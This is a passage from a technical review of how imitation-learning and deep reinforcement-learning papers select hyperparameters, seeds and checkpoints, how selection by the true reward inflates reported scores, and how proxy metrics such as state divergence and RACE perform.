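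The paper's main claim is that both adversarial methods, AIRL and FAIRL, beat behavioral cloning (BC). With 4 demonstrations on HalfCheetah, AIRL's return was 8043, FAIRL's was 7924 and BC's was −62. Picking the best of 16 configurations could not produce a gap that large, but a badly tuned BC could contribute to it. The paper states that all models were tuned with similar budgets, but its tuning appendix covers only AIRL and FAIRL.

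BC's scores on robots with the same name can differ greatly between papers, which is some reason to want the missing details. On Ant, Ghasemipour and colleagues' BC policy had a return of 147 with 32 demonstrations, about 2% of the return of DAgger, a method that can query the demonstrator for the right action in new states. In the GAIL paper, Ho and Ermon also trained BC on Ant, with 25 similarly thinned-out demonstrations, and their returns convert to a normalised score of 0.77. This doesn't prove that Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned BC badly, because the two teams used different demonstrators and policy networks.

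#### Searches that use the reward openly

In the bimanual comparison, the researchers disclose that they selected by reward, and they publish the values their automatic optimiser could choose from. For BC alone, these values allow 1,296 combinations, far more than anyone would train, so the amount of tuning depends on how many the optimiser tried. The researchers say only that it tried many configurations for each method. They kept the default network for Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, because it worked well without tuning.

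*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* also includes a check on how much the search mattered. After tuning, the researchers moved each method's settings up or down by 15% and averaged its performance over a set of these combinations. GAIL was among the best methods at its tuned settings, but its standardised reward in this test was −1.35, while the other five methods scored between 0.25 and 0.35 and the demonstrator scored 0.29. The researchers allowed roughly two days of training and expected GAIL to do better with more. Even so, GAIL behaved here like the sensitive methods that gain most from tuning on return.

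A team can run a rival method with its inventors' published settings instead of searching for new ones. Gavenski and colleagues point out that imitation researchers usually record their own demonstrations and then run every baseline on data it was not created for. Published settings may therefore suit the new data poorly, but they note that the alternative can be a vast search for each baseline. A team that tunes its own method on the new demonstrations and copies the rival's settings from an older paper has tuned the two methods unequally, even if it reports every value it used.

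### How teams chose checkpoints

Ho and Ermon decided when to stop training BC without using the reward. They set aside 30% of the recorded state-action pairs and trained until prediction error on these pairs stopped falling. With 4 demonstrations of about 50 pairs each, this left BC only about 140 pairs to learn from. They describe no such split for GAIL.

Ghasemipour and colleagues write that they saved each model at its best "validation loss". According to a footnote, this means the average return on 10 test episodes, not prediction error on held-out data as it would in supervised learning. A reader who skips the footnote could easily miss that the checkpoint rule needs the true reward, so a user without one could not follow it. After training, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran the saved policy for another 50 episodes and reported that result. The new episodes remove the bias from lucky returns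 in the original ten, but the policy still benefits from having been selected using the true reward.

The researchers in the bimanual comparison skipped this last step. They evaluated each policy ten times during training, over 10 attempts each time, and reported the highest of the ten averages. They chose this rule because different algorithms reach their best performance at different times, as some overfit or become unstable. That is true, but taking the highest average also favors lucky results. The demonstrator's average reward was 64.03 with a standard error of 0.45 over 600 demonstrations, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 for single attempts. The average of 10 attempts then has a standard deviation of about 3.5, and the highest of ten such averages is expected to be about 5.4 above the true value. By this rough calculation, a perfect copy of the demonstrator would get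 a reported reward of about 69 instead of 64.

This may help explain why, in the environment without added noise, GAIL, Diffusion Policy and a third method called ACT all outscored their demonstrator at every dataset size. The learned policies may really have been slightly faster or more precise. But the researchers reported the demonstrator's average and each learner's best evaluation, so some of the difference probably comes from choosing each learner's best result.

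Zhu and colleagues are the most open about this problem. They trained four policies on 1,000 scripted demonstrations of inserting a cable connector. Two were vision-language-action models, which also take a written instruction, and the others were Diffusion Policy and ACT, which predicts sequences of actions. For each policy, they kept the three checkpoints that most often brought the connector within 2 cm of the socket, tested each one 64 times and reported the best result. They warn that these figures are optimistic because they selected checkpoints using the evaluation attempts rather than a separate validation set.

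They also publish the results for all three retained checkpoints, so readers can see what the choice was worth:

| Policy | Training steps | Reached the socket | Inserted the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 25,000 | 43.8% | 3.1% |
| ACT | 40,000 | 54.7% | 9.4% |
| ACT | 100,000 | 60.9% | 29.7% |
| Diffusion Policy | 140,000 | 29.7% | 17.2% |
| Diffusion Policy | 190,000 | 35.9% | 17.2% |
| Diffusion Policy | 200,000 | 37.5% | 20.3% |

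ACT's lead at inserting the connector depends on the checkpoint. At 40,000 steps, ACT succeeded about half as often as Diffusion Policy's weakest retained checkpoint. However, the best checkpoint of each policy was also its last, so reporting the final policy would have given the same two numbers. The optimism that Zhu and colleagues warn about therefore had little effect on this comparison. For the two vision-language-action models, the best checkpoint came before the end of training, but they reached the socket in only 7 and 4 of 64 attempts, so choosing that checkpoint could not have inflated their results much.

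For π0.5, one of these models, the difference in training length matters more. It was trained for 50,000 steps, compared with 100,000 to 300,000 for the others, and part of its network stayed frozen. Zhu and colleagues give these as the main reasons for its poor result and say the architecture may not be at fault. Without this explanation, readers could take the score as strong evidence against the model.

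They chose checkpoints by success in the simulator, where it is easy to measure. On the physical robot, they instead picked the checkpoint with the lowest prediction error on held-out demonstrations, which needs no robot trials. Kim and colleagues found a similar measure unreliable for ranking checkpoints, but a user without a success signal could apply this rule. The simulator scores may be a poor guide to what the hardware rule would have selected.

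Some teams restrict which checkpoints they can choose from. Jia and Chen (2026), in *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning*, train a policy by reinforcement learning and have it imitate its own fastest successes. Their method already receives the reward, so using it to select a checkpoint is legitimate. They report the highest moving-average success rate within the last 10% of training. This prevents a run that peaks early and then collapses from being scored at its peak, though taking the maximum still favours noisy runs. They then test the chosen checkpoint on 2,000 further episodes per task and seed, which gives a second success rate that depends very little on evaluation luck. Omi and colleagues are stricter and always use the final checkpoint.

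### What the seeds measure

The number of training runs behind a score is often hard to work out, because the plus-or-minus figures in results tables can measure different things. Ho and Ermon averaged over 50 episodes, and on the four simplest tasks also over seven separately trained policies. They mention no repeated training for the other five tasks, including Ant and Humanoid, so the spread there appears to measure how much one policy varies between episodes, not how much results would vary if the policy were trained again.

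Their results for BC on the Walker robot suggest that this matters. The average return was 5947 with 11 demonstrations, 1264 with 18 and 1599 with 25. More recordings from the same demonstrator should not normally cut BC's return by three quarters. The most likely explanation is that results vary widely between single training runs or with the particular demonstrations drawn for each dataset. A reader who saw only the column for 11 demonstrations would think BC had nearly matched GAIL, which scored 6850.

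In *WireCraft*, Zhu and colleagues report means and standard deviations over four seeds for each imitation checkpoint, but these seeds set the randomness of test attempts by the same trained policy. Fu and colleagues use five training runs, but their results tables give only the means, so a reader can't tell how much the runs differed.

Ghasemipour and colleagues used three seeds per configuration in the search and three in the final results, but they don't say whether these were the same runs. If they were, the winning scores contain selection bias. In the normal model with σ = τ = 0.10, the normalised score of the best of 16 configurations with three seeds each would be about 0.05 too high. AIRL's and FAIRL's scores would both be inflated, so the bias would probably affect their absolute scores more than their ranking.

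Gavenski and colleagues raise a separate problem with seeds in their survey. They found that imitation papers rarely explain how they choose the environment's seed, which fixes the state in which an episode starts. Some papers use the same seed for the demonstrator and the learner. The learner may then start from a recorded state, and it can match the demonstrator's return by repeating the recorded actions without having learned what to do in other states. Even with a new seed, the starting state may be close to a recorded one, which makes some test episodes easier than others.

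This is a form of testing on the training data, and it needs no access to the reward. It probably helps methods that memorise the recordings more than methods that learn to recover from mistakes, so it could change a ranking as well as raise scores. Averaging over many starting states reduces the problem, but the surveyed papers use from 5 to 100 test episodes.

Of these sources, the survey comes closest to a broad check of reporting habits, but it gives no figure for how many papers omit their choice of seeds. It found that 42 of the 66 test environments in the papers it reviewed appeared in only one paper. For those 42, no other paper in the survey reports a score to compare, so readers have only the paper's own account of how much tuning went into its result.

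## Evidence from deep reinforcement learning on seeds and tuning

The best-documented cases of lucky seeds and uneven tuning come from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the algorithm receives the true reward. These cases matter for imitation learning because most imitation methods that learn a reward also use a reinforcement learning algorithm to train a policy on it. The original versions of GAIL and AIRL both use TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can move the policy. TRPO's results vary a lot between seeds even when the reward is fixed and correct, and there is little reason to expect them to vary less when the reward comes from a classifier that is still being trained.

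BC may be less noisy because it contains no reinforcement learning. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained each algorithm 100 times per task and measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the possible score range. On 21 simulated control tasks, this gap averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. It never exceeded 5% in their supervised learning experiments, but those tested image classification. A BC policy with a steady prediction error can still have an erratic return because its mistakes compound. BC's large swings on the Walker robot in the GAIL paper suggest that this happens.

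### One configuration, two different results

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with the best configuration they had found, changing only the seed. They split the runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), enough to look like results from different algorithms. On Hopper, the same procedure gave no significant difference (p = 0.18).

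*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) made this result widely known. It reports the same test statistic for HalfCheetah, so the two papers are a single piece of evidence on this point.

The p-value may overstate the evidence, because Islam and colleagues averaged their test over the whole of training. All ten runs share a configuration, so there is no true difference to find, and a valid test would give a p-value this low for only about one split in 600. Ten runs can also be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and neither team reports how many of the other splits would show a similar gap. The experiment therefore shows that seeds alone can produce such a gap, but not how often they do.

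Even so, it shows that a team that can choose which five of ten runs to report can make an algorithm look clearly better than itself. Islam and colleagues note that choosing seeds this way could also make a baseline look worse, and they point to a public code library that includes a search for the best seed. Henderson and colleagues list the number of runs behind the results in seven well-known papers. Two reported only their best few runs, and the others averaged between three and nine runs. In an imitation learning paper, picking the best runs by return would both favor lucky runs and leak the ground-truth reward into the reported results.

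In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often randomly drawn seeds produce a false difference between algorithms. They first compared two groups of five runs on HalfCheetah and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although both groups used the same implementation of DDPG, another common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then repeatedly drew two groups from a set of 42 DDPG runs and counted how often the groups differed significantly at the 5% level. With five runs per group, the false positive rate was slightly above 5% for Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, and about 10% for a test based on bootstrap intervals.

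A team that doesn't choose seeds by their results and uses a suitable test will therefore rarely find a false difference on a single task. But most papers use several tasks. With ten independent tasks and a 5% error rate on each, the chance of at least one false difference is about 40%, and a paper that highlights the tasks where its method won is likely to include any false differences in its favor.

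### How many runs a comparison needs

Too few runs can also hide a real difference. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that explores by adding noise to its network's parameters. With five seeds, the average returns were 3523 and 4905, but the 39% gap was not significant (p = 0.10). They calculated that a test with five seeds would miss a true gap of this size 51% of the time, and a test with ten seeds 19% of the time. With ten seeds, the averages were 3690 and 5323, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

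The same calculation applies to normalised scores. Suppose two methods differ by 0.07, as GAIL and AIRL do on the Ant robot, and each method's scores have a spread of 0.10 across seeds. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 26 runs per method. Fu and colleagues used five, so they were right not to emphasise the gap.

The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on how noisy the scores are, and a small pilot study can badly underestimate that noise. In one example from Colas and colleagues, a comparison needs 17 seeds, but an unlucky pilot with five runs would give an estimate of 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most imitation papers use for their final results. Their follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), compares the error rates of several tests when scores are not normal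 or the two methods have unequal variances.

Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 tasks, and about 68% of the score distributions departed significantly from normal. Some had two peaks. On a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO runs failed. At that failure rate, two groups of five runs will differ by two or more failures about 30% of the time, enough to make their averages very different.

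Newer algorithms can vary less across seeds. TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model of the task, had an average spread of 12% on the 21 tasks where PPO had 29%. Seed noise therefore depends partly on the algorithm, so an imitation method's stability may depend on which reinforcement learning algorithm it uses.

### Published rankings on reanalysis

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* shows how these problems affected published rankings. Its main case is Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that gives an agent only two to three hours of play per game. Most earlier papers had reported three or five runs. The paper reanalyzes five algorithms using 100 training runs of each, repeatedly drawing small sets of runs to see what results a typical paper could have obtained.

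Many of the published differences were smaller than the noise. With five runs, the gain of the algorithm SPR over DrQ could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 is average human performance. A larger sample of runs suggests that the published order of two other algorithms, DER and OTR, may be wrong.

The clearest reversal came from reporting maximum scores. The CURL paper compared CURL's highest score during training with a DER score that DER's developers had measured in the usual way. When the reanalysis used DER's highest score too, it was far above the score published for CURL. When both methods are evaluated by the same rule, the evidence strongly favours DER. Selection bias also explains much of SUNRISE's published advantage over DER, which was the baseline in the test with the dummy hyperparameter.

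Those cases are worse than the bimanual manipulation study because a rule used for only one method adds its whole inflation to that method's lead. The bimanual study applied its maximum rule to every learned policy, which inflates all their scores and may favour noisier methods.

The paper also re-examined results on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose simulated robots resemble those in imitation benchmarks. Most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had reportedly improved on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of holding when one run of each algorithm was compared on a randomly chosen game. For another, the chance was 40% to 50%.

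These figures mostly show that the original evidence was weak, not that the newer methods were no better. A method can win only 60% of such comparisons and still have a higher average score. Additional runs also sometimes confirmed a gain. SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more. The comparison of CURL and DER is unusual because the larger experiment strongly supports the opposite ranking.

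### Tuning effort and sensitivity to settings

Giving every method the same settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Henderson and colleagues varied the size of the policy network for several algorithms and also ran TRPO from three public code libraries. These are some of the average returns on HalfCheetah over five runs:

| Algorithm and code | Two layers of 64 units | Layers of 400 and 300 units |
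|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 1939 | 1791 |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 | 738 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 | −155 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2201 | −1180 |

PPO beats every version of TRPO with the small network but loses to all of them with the large one. A comparison that used only the large network would give every method the same architecture and could still lead to the wrong conclusion about PPO. Henderson and colleagues suggest that PPO might need changes to other settings to work with a larger network.

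Differences between code libraries are just as much of a problem. The three versions of TRPO had the same policy network and mostly the same settings, yet the best return was more than nine times the worst. A GAIL baseline built on one of these libraries could therefore do well or badly for reasons unrelated to GAIL. Copying hyperparameters from an earlier paper does not prevent this, since the best values may depend on the code.

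Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied 7 to 11 hyperparameters for each of three algorithms, with five seeds per value. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. On any one task, one or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the effect, but these differed between tasks. A team that tunes only the two or three settings it considers important may easily miss the one that matters for a baseline.

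They also repeated whole searches, which shows how much the result of a single search can depend on luck. Each search had a budget of ten full training runs. On a pendulum task with three hyperparameters to tune, random search ended with an average cost of 401 and a standard deviation of 363 across five repetitions (lower is better). DEHB, a method that tries many configurations in short runs and continues only the promising ones, ended at 119 with a standard deviation of 12. Two teams with the same budget could therefore report very different scores for one algorithm because they used different search methods or because one team was unlucky.

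#### Configurations that fit their tuning seeds

Eimer and colleagues found that the effect of a hyperparameter can depend strongly on the seed. A search that scores configurations on a few seeds may therefore choose one that suits those seeds but does worse on others. This is the selection bias described earlier, but some configurations may also vary much more across seeds than others. They propose using separate seeds for tuning and for the final test. They note that papers rarely report which seeds they used for either, so readers usually can't tell whether the two sets overlapped.

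However, reusing a seed does not always reproduce a run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* compared two sets of 100 DER runs with the same seeds and found only a small correlation between their scores, because some GPU calculations vary from one run to the next. On such hardware, retraining the winning configuration may remove most of the luck even with the old seeds. New seeds are still safer and require no more compute.

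#### Methods that need more tuning

A new component can raise a method's best score while making the method harder to tune. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes two metrics that relate an algorithm's performance to its hyperparameters, and applies them to forms of advantage normalisation, which rescale estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. These improved performance but also made it more sensitive to the hyperparameters, and in some cases increased the number of hyperparameters to which it was sensitive.

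A results table that gives only tuned scores would show the improvement but not how much extra tuning it took. This omission matters more in imitation learning, because a user without a reward has no reliable way to do that tuning.

A sensitivity curve plots performance against the value of one hyperparameter. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* explains that an algorithm is easy to set up for a new use if its curve stays nearly flat over a wide range, and hard to set up if performance varies greatly within a narrow range. The curve can mislead if the tested values miss the best region. The guide also stresses that this analysis is meant to help researchers understand the algorithm and shouldn't become another search for a record score.

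### Which policy a run should return

A policy often gets worse during training and may recover later, so the final checkpoint need not be the best one. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested three ways to deal with this. They trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each and compared these rules:

- Last: return the final policy.
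- Train: return the policy with the highest average return over the 50 most recent training episodes.
- Validation: regularly test the current policy in five separate episodes and return the one with the highest average.

Each policy's final score estimated its actual performance from 500 starting states that the validation rule had not used. This prevents a lucky validation result from inflating the score.

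All three rules usually chose a reasonably good policy. On a scale where 0 is the worst policy in the run and 1 is the best, the median choice scored above 0.75 in 61 of 63 combinations of rule, task and training phase. Validation was the best of the three, and did better in about 66% of comparisons with each of the other rules. Its advantage was greatest when performance had fallen far from its peak. Excluding ties, it beat the final policy in 66% of cases with little decline, 95% with moderate decline and all cases with severe decline. On the lunar lander task, where policies hardly declined, keeping the final policy worked well.

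Echevarrieta and colleagues tuned the train and validation rules for the highest accuracy on the same seven tasks used in the comparison, while the last rule has no settings to tune. This unequal tuning probably favoured validation slightly, but it is unlikely to explain win rates as high as 95%.

The results also complicate the advice to report the final checkpoint. That rule prevents teams from picking a lucky peak, but it penalises algorithms whose performance fluctuates. Whether this is fair depends on whether the user has access to the reward. A user with access can run validation episodes to find a good earlier policy, so the final score is lower than what they could achieve.

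### What does not carry over to imitation

The validation rule ranks policies by their true return, and the train rule averages the true rewards from training episodes. An imitation user who has neither the reward nor a good proxy metric can therefore use only the last rule. Following the practice recommended for reinforcement learning would leak the true reward into an imitation benchmark.

The same goes for the tuning studies, which could legitimately choose configurations by return. These experiments can measure noise and the effects of unequal tuning effort, but not how much an imitation score depends on information the method isn't allowed to use.

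More careful tuning can increase the benefit of leakage. In the earlier example with 25 configurations, seed noise lowered the expected true score of the chosen configuration by about 0.06, and adding seeds to the search recovers part of that loss. The reported score then measures the chosen configuration more accurately, but that configuration is even better than what a user without the reward could expect to find.

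The size of seed effects may also differ in imitation learning, where the classifier and the choice of demonstrations add variation. But on easy tasks, many methods match the demonstrator on nearly every run, which leaves little room for scores to vary. In Omi and colleagues' data, which include imitation methods, configurations usually seem to matter more than seeds across a whole search range, so the information used to choose between configurations could have a large effect. Measuring that effect requires keeping the same set of trained policies and changing only the rule for choosing among them.

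## Experiments that change only how the winner is selected

A researcher can measure the effect of leakage by selecting a winner from the same set of trained policies twice, first by environment return and then by a proxy metric.

Many studies offer weaker evidence, reporting how well a proxy correlates with return or task success across a set of policies. A proxy can correlate highly by separating policies that work from policies that fail completely, and still be useless for finding the best of the good ones. The correlation also doesn't measure how much performance a user would lose by using the proxy to choose a policy.

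### A hundred simulated searches

Hussenot and colleagues switched the selection rule for three methods on nine tasks. Five were robot walking and running tasks from the Gym suite (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid). The other four were Adroit hand tasks (pen, door, hammer and relocate). In relocate, the hand carries an object to a target.

The methods were BC, an adversarial method close to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, and PWIL (primal Wasserstein imitation learning). PWIL computes its reward from an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the policy's state-action pairs and the demonstrator's, so it needs no classifier. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of points is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other.

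Hussenot and colleagues gave each method 11 demonstrations per Gym task or 20 per Adroit task, and held out five more. Unlike Ho and Ermon, they did not thin out the recordings, because they saw little practical reason for a step that mainly makes the task harder for BC.

Hussenot and colleagues drew 100 random configurations for every method and task and trained each with five seeds, for a total of 13,500 policies. According to the appendix, they varied eight settings for BC and ten for each of the other two methods, so BC's search was not much simpler.

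They then simulated practitioners who each drew 25 of the 100 configurations, looked at the final policies from one seed, and kept the best one according to a selection rule. Twenty searches for each of the five seeds gave 100 searches per rule. The searches overlap heavily because they reuse the same training runs, so they provide less independent evidence than 100 real searches would.

These were the selection rules:

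- Environment return, which represents the usual leaky practice.
- Action error: the mean squared difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's in recorded states.
- State divergence: the Wasserstein distance between the states that the policy visits in ten simulated episodes and the states in the demonstrations.
- Random network distillation: the error of a network that learned, on demonstration states only, to predict the output of a fixed random network. The error tends to be small in states that resemble the demonstrations.
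- Imitation return: the sum of the method's own learned rewards over an episode, which BC does not have.

Action error needs only the recordings. The other three proxies require running the policy in the simulator.

#### What each rule selected

With both the configuration and the checkpoint selected by return, all three methods matched or beat the demonstrator on almost every task. Switching from return to the proxies lowered the scores of all three methods substantially on the Adroit tasks and less on the Gym tasks. Hussenot and colleagues published these comparisons as bar charts without numbers, so the exact gaps are hard to state.

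State divergence was the best proxy for all three methods. Using it to select both the method and the configuration gave an average return close to the demonstrator's on both suites. This is consistent with the large gap on Adroit for two reasons. A practitioner who trains all three methods can avoid one that fails on a particular task. Return-based selection also often gave scores above the demonstrator's, so a policy could fall well short of those scores and still perform acceptably.

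Selecting by action error worked less well, though it still found policies with at least 75% of the demonstrator's score for some combinations of method and task. It was a poor way to choose between methods, because BC minimises action error in training and so its policies had the lowest error even where policies from the other methods clearly had higher returns.

Random network distillation worked well on Gym but less well on Adroit, perhaps because episodes on the hand tasks start from more varied states.

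Imitation return, the most obvious substitute for the true reward, was usually a worse selection criterion than action error. In adversarial imitation, the classifier changes throughout training, so the same learned reward can mean different things in two runs or at two points in one run. The scale of the reward can also depend on the configuration. Hussenot and colleagues suspect that the upper bound behind PWIL's reward is too loose.

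Proxies were also used to choose when to stop training. Using state divergence to pick an earlier checkpoint almost always raised the return when the final policies had not already solved the task. PWIL gained most from this on Adroit. Proxies worked about as well with the training demonstrations as with held-out ones, so a user with few demonstrations may do better to train on all of them.

Hussenot and colleagues also measured how well each proxy correlated with return, and state divergence again came first. But they first rebalanced the policies so that their returns covered the range evenly. This makes the test easier, because telling a robot that runs from one that falls over is easier than ranking two that run. Real searches don't produce such an even mix, so the simulated searches are stronger evidence for state divergence.

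That evidence comes from tasks in which the simulator gives the full state as a short list of numbers and the demonstrator performs well. With camera images, a user would first have to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists is meaningful. Hussenot and colleagues leave images, partly hidden states and poor demonstrations as open problems.

### Settings borrowed from another task

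A practitioner without a reward for their task may have one for a similar task. Hussenot and colleagues therefore chose configurations by return on one task and measured how well they worked on another. They always chose the checkpoint by state divergence, so return affected only the choice of configuration.

Adversarial imitation scored 1.10 on Humanoid with settings tuned on Humanoid and 0.06 with settings tuned on Hopper. Its best Humanoid score with settings tuned on a different task was 0.31, using those from Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the same method scored at least 0.83 whichever task the settings were tuned on.

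Averaging their results within each suite shows how this affects comparisons between methods:

| Method | Gym, tuned on the same task | Gym, tuned on another Gym task | Adroit, tuned on the same task | Adroit, tuned on another Adroit task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Adversarial imitation | 1.08 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| PWIL | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

On Gym, adversarial imitation beats BC by 0.29 when both methods are tuned using the return on the task itself. The lead disappears when the settings come from other tasks. The reversal is clearest on Humanoid, where adversarial imitation leads BC by 1.10 to 0.65 after tuning on the task but loses with settings from any of the other eight tasks. The model of proxy correlation predicts this pattern for a sensitive method and a stable one.

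PWIL still leads on Gym with borrowed settings, but on Adroit it is the weakest method in both columns. These results don't fit a simple rule that complicated methods depend on leakage.

These differences overstate what a user loses without the return, because some settings that are good on one task are wrong for another, and the scores for settings tuned on the same task also benefit from lucky training runs. Selecting by state divergence on the task itself worked better than borrowing settings from other tasks, even when the borrowed settings had the best average return over all the other tasks in the suite. Borrowing is still attractive when a user can't run a new search for each task.

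The direction of borrowing also matters. BC settings tuned on Gym tasks worked well on most Adroit tasks, but settings tuned on the door task scored only 0.15 on HalfCheetah and 0.25 on Walker2d. (The paper's text describes the opposite direction, but its tables clearly show this one.)

#### Cloned policies that beat their demonstrator

BC copies the demonstrator's actions, so it should not normally outperform the demonstrator. But some BC policies selected by return did, most visibly on the pen task. Hussenot and colleagues call this an artefact of the selection process.

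The results with borrowed settings partly support this explanation. On pen, BC scored 1.05 with settings tuned on that task and 0.85 on average with settings from the other eight tasks, so its advantage over the demonstrator disappears. On hammer, it scored 1.24 and 1.07. Selection accounts for most of that advantage on hammer, but the remaining 0.07 can't come from choosing settings by return on hammer. BC may have smoothed out some of the demonstrator's erratic actions, which would be a real improvement.

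A score above 1 in a table of BC results is therefore a warning sign that selection may have inflated it, but it isn't proof.

### Choosing checkpoints without the reward

In *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues kept the configurations fixed and changed only how they chose checkpoints. They studied imitation from states alone, such as learning from a video of a task with no record of the controls. They compared their method, SOIL-TDM, with OPOLO, f-IRL and FORM on five simulated robots.

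SOIL-TDM trains a policy to produce state sequences that are as likely as possible under a model of the demonstrator's state sequences. Its training loss estimates the divergence between the two distributions of sequences. Unlike an adversarial loss, this estimate should fall steadily as the policy improves, so the researchers argue that it reliably indicates when the policy is good.

In place of environment return, each method used a signal available during its own training:

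| Method | Signal for choosing a checkpoint without return |
|---|---|
| SOIL-TDM | Lowest policy loss, based on the estimated divergence |
| FORM | Estimated return from its learned models of state changes |
| f-IRL | Lowest estimated divergence between the visited and demonstrated states |
| OPOLO | Lowest policy loss, or highest learned reward over ten consecutive epochs |

When the researchers selected checkpoints without using the return, SOIL-TDM matched or beat the other methods except on Humanoid with two and four demonstrations and on Walker with two. OPOLO and f-IRL varied widely. FORM was steadier but generally scored lower with one or two demonstrations. The researchers describe SOIL-TDM as competitive with or better than the other methods when they used the return to select checkpoints.

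They present the scores as plots and don't list where two methods changed places. Their account therefore supports the claim that SOIL-TDM had a clearer advantage without return, but it doesn't support a count of ranking reversals.

The comparison is informative but not neutral, because Boborzi and colleagues were testing their own method and chose the stopping signals for the competing methods. One of the two signals for OPOLO was its learned reward, a kind of proxy that Hussenot and colleagues had already found unreliable for adversarial methods. Selecting policies for all four methods with the same measure of state divergence would have shown whether OPOLO produced worse policies or its stopping signals were worse at identifying the good ones.

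Tuning may not have been equal either. OPOLO and f-IRL ran with their official default settings for each task, although the demonstrations came from a new kind of demonstrator policy. SOIL-TDM's discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, was 0.7 on HalfCheetah and Walker and 0.9 on the other robots. Each result comes from only three training runs with ten test episodes each, which is very few for an unstable adversarial method.

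### Robot policies with task success as the hidden signal

In robot manipulation, the measure that researchers hide from the learner is usually task success, such as whether the robot put the object in the right place. Many manipulation policies learn by behavioral cloning (BC), where the standard proxy for task success is validation loss, the training loss computed on held-out demonstrations.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports that in robomimic, a 2021 study by Mandlekar and colleagues of learning manipulation from human demonstrations, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best checkpoint. At 100%, the chosen policy never succeeds, even though training produced one that does.

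#### RACE as a replacement

Kim and colleagues designed RACE to choose checkpoints using held-out successful recordings, without running the robot. They wanted to fix two faults of average prediction error: it penalises small deviations that a robot can recover from, and it gives full weight to predictions late in a recording even if an earlier mistake would have stopped the robot from getting that far.

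RACE first asks how much successful actions differ in similar situations, and uses this to set a threshold η for each moment. If the policy's action deviates from the recorded one by δ, its score is

w = exp(−max(δ/η − 1, 0))

Any deviation within the threshold scores 1, so copying more closely doesn't raise the score. RACE calculates this score separately for groups of actions, such as movement and rotation, and combines the results into one score p for each moment. It then multiplies the scores from the start of the recording up to each moment and averages these running products over time.

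Suppose a policy with one action group makes a single error of twice the threshold in a recording of 100 steps. That step scores about 0.37, and this score multiplies every later term. An error just after step 10 gives an overall score of about 0.43, while the same error just after step 90 gives about 0.94.

On their eight simulated tasks, Kim and colleagues trained policies with ten seeds each and tested every checkpoint in 200 attempts. They scored each proxy by its normalised regret: the success rate of the best checkpoint minus that of the selected one, divided by the gap between the best and worst checkpoints. A value of 0 means the proxy selected the best checkpoint, and 1 means it selected the worst.

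| Task | Squared action error | Validation loss | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Cleanup | 0.754 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| Can Sort | 0.730 | 0.981 | 0.037 |
| Coffee | 0.139 | 0.698 | 0.184 |
| Drawer Cleanup | 0.645 | 0.010 | 0.172 |
| Lift Tray | 0.587 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Pouring | 0.165 | 0.067 | 0.123 |
| Threading | 0.641 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| Three Piece Assembly | 0.302 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Average | 0.495 | 0.238 | 0.082 |

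Selecting checkpoints by validation loss worked nearly as well as selecting them by measured success on six tasks, and better than RACE on three of those six. But on Can Sort, validation loss picked almost the worst checkpoint. A team that had tested it only on Box Cleanup and Lift Tray would have had good reason to trust it and could not have foreseen this failure. RACE has the lowest average mainly because it avoids such bad picks.

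Selection bias in the best checkpoint's score probably makes all the regrets slightly too high, but it can't explain the difference between 0.08 and 0.50.

The results also show why correlation is a poor substitute for regret. On Pouring, RACE had a slightly higher rank correlation with success than another proxy, off-manifold norm (0.80 against 0.78), but RACE's regret was more than twice as high (0.123 against 0.051).

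Kim and colleagues then ran 1,800 attempts on a physical robot arm. For a diffusion policy, both validation loss and squared action error ranked the checkpoints in roughly reverse order. Both metrics were more accurate for the vision-language-action model π0.5. RACE ranked the checkpoints of both policies more accurately than the other metrics did.

One experiment shows that action error can be misleading. It compared two versions of a policy, one with small random errors added throughout its actions and one with larger errors added only during the delicate step of aligning a lid with a box. Squared action error changed by almost the same amount in both versions, but success fell by 4 percentage points in the first and 40 in the second.

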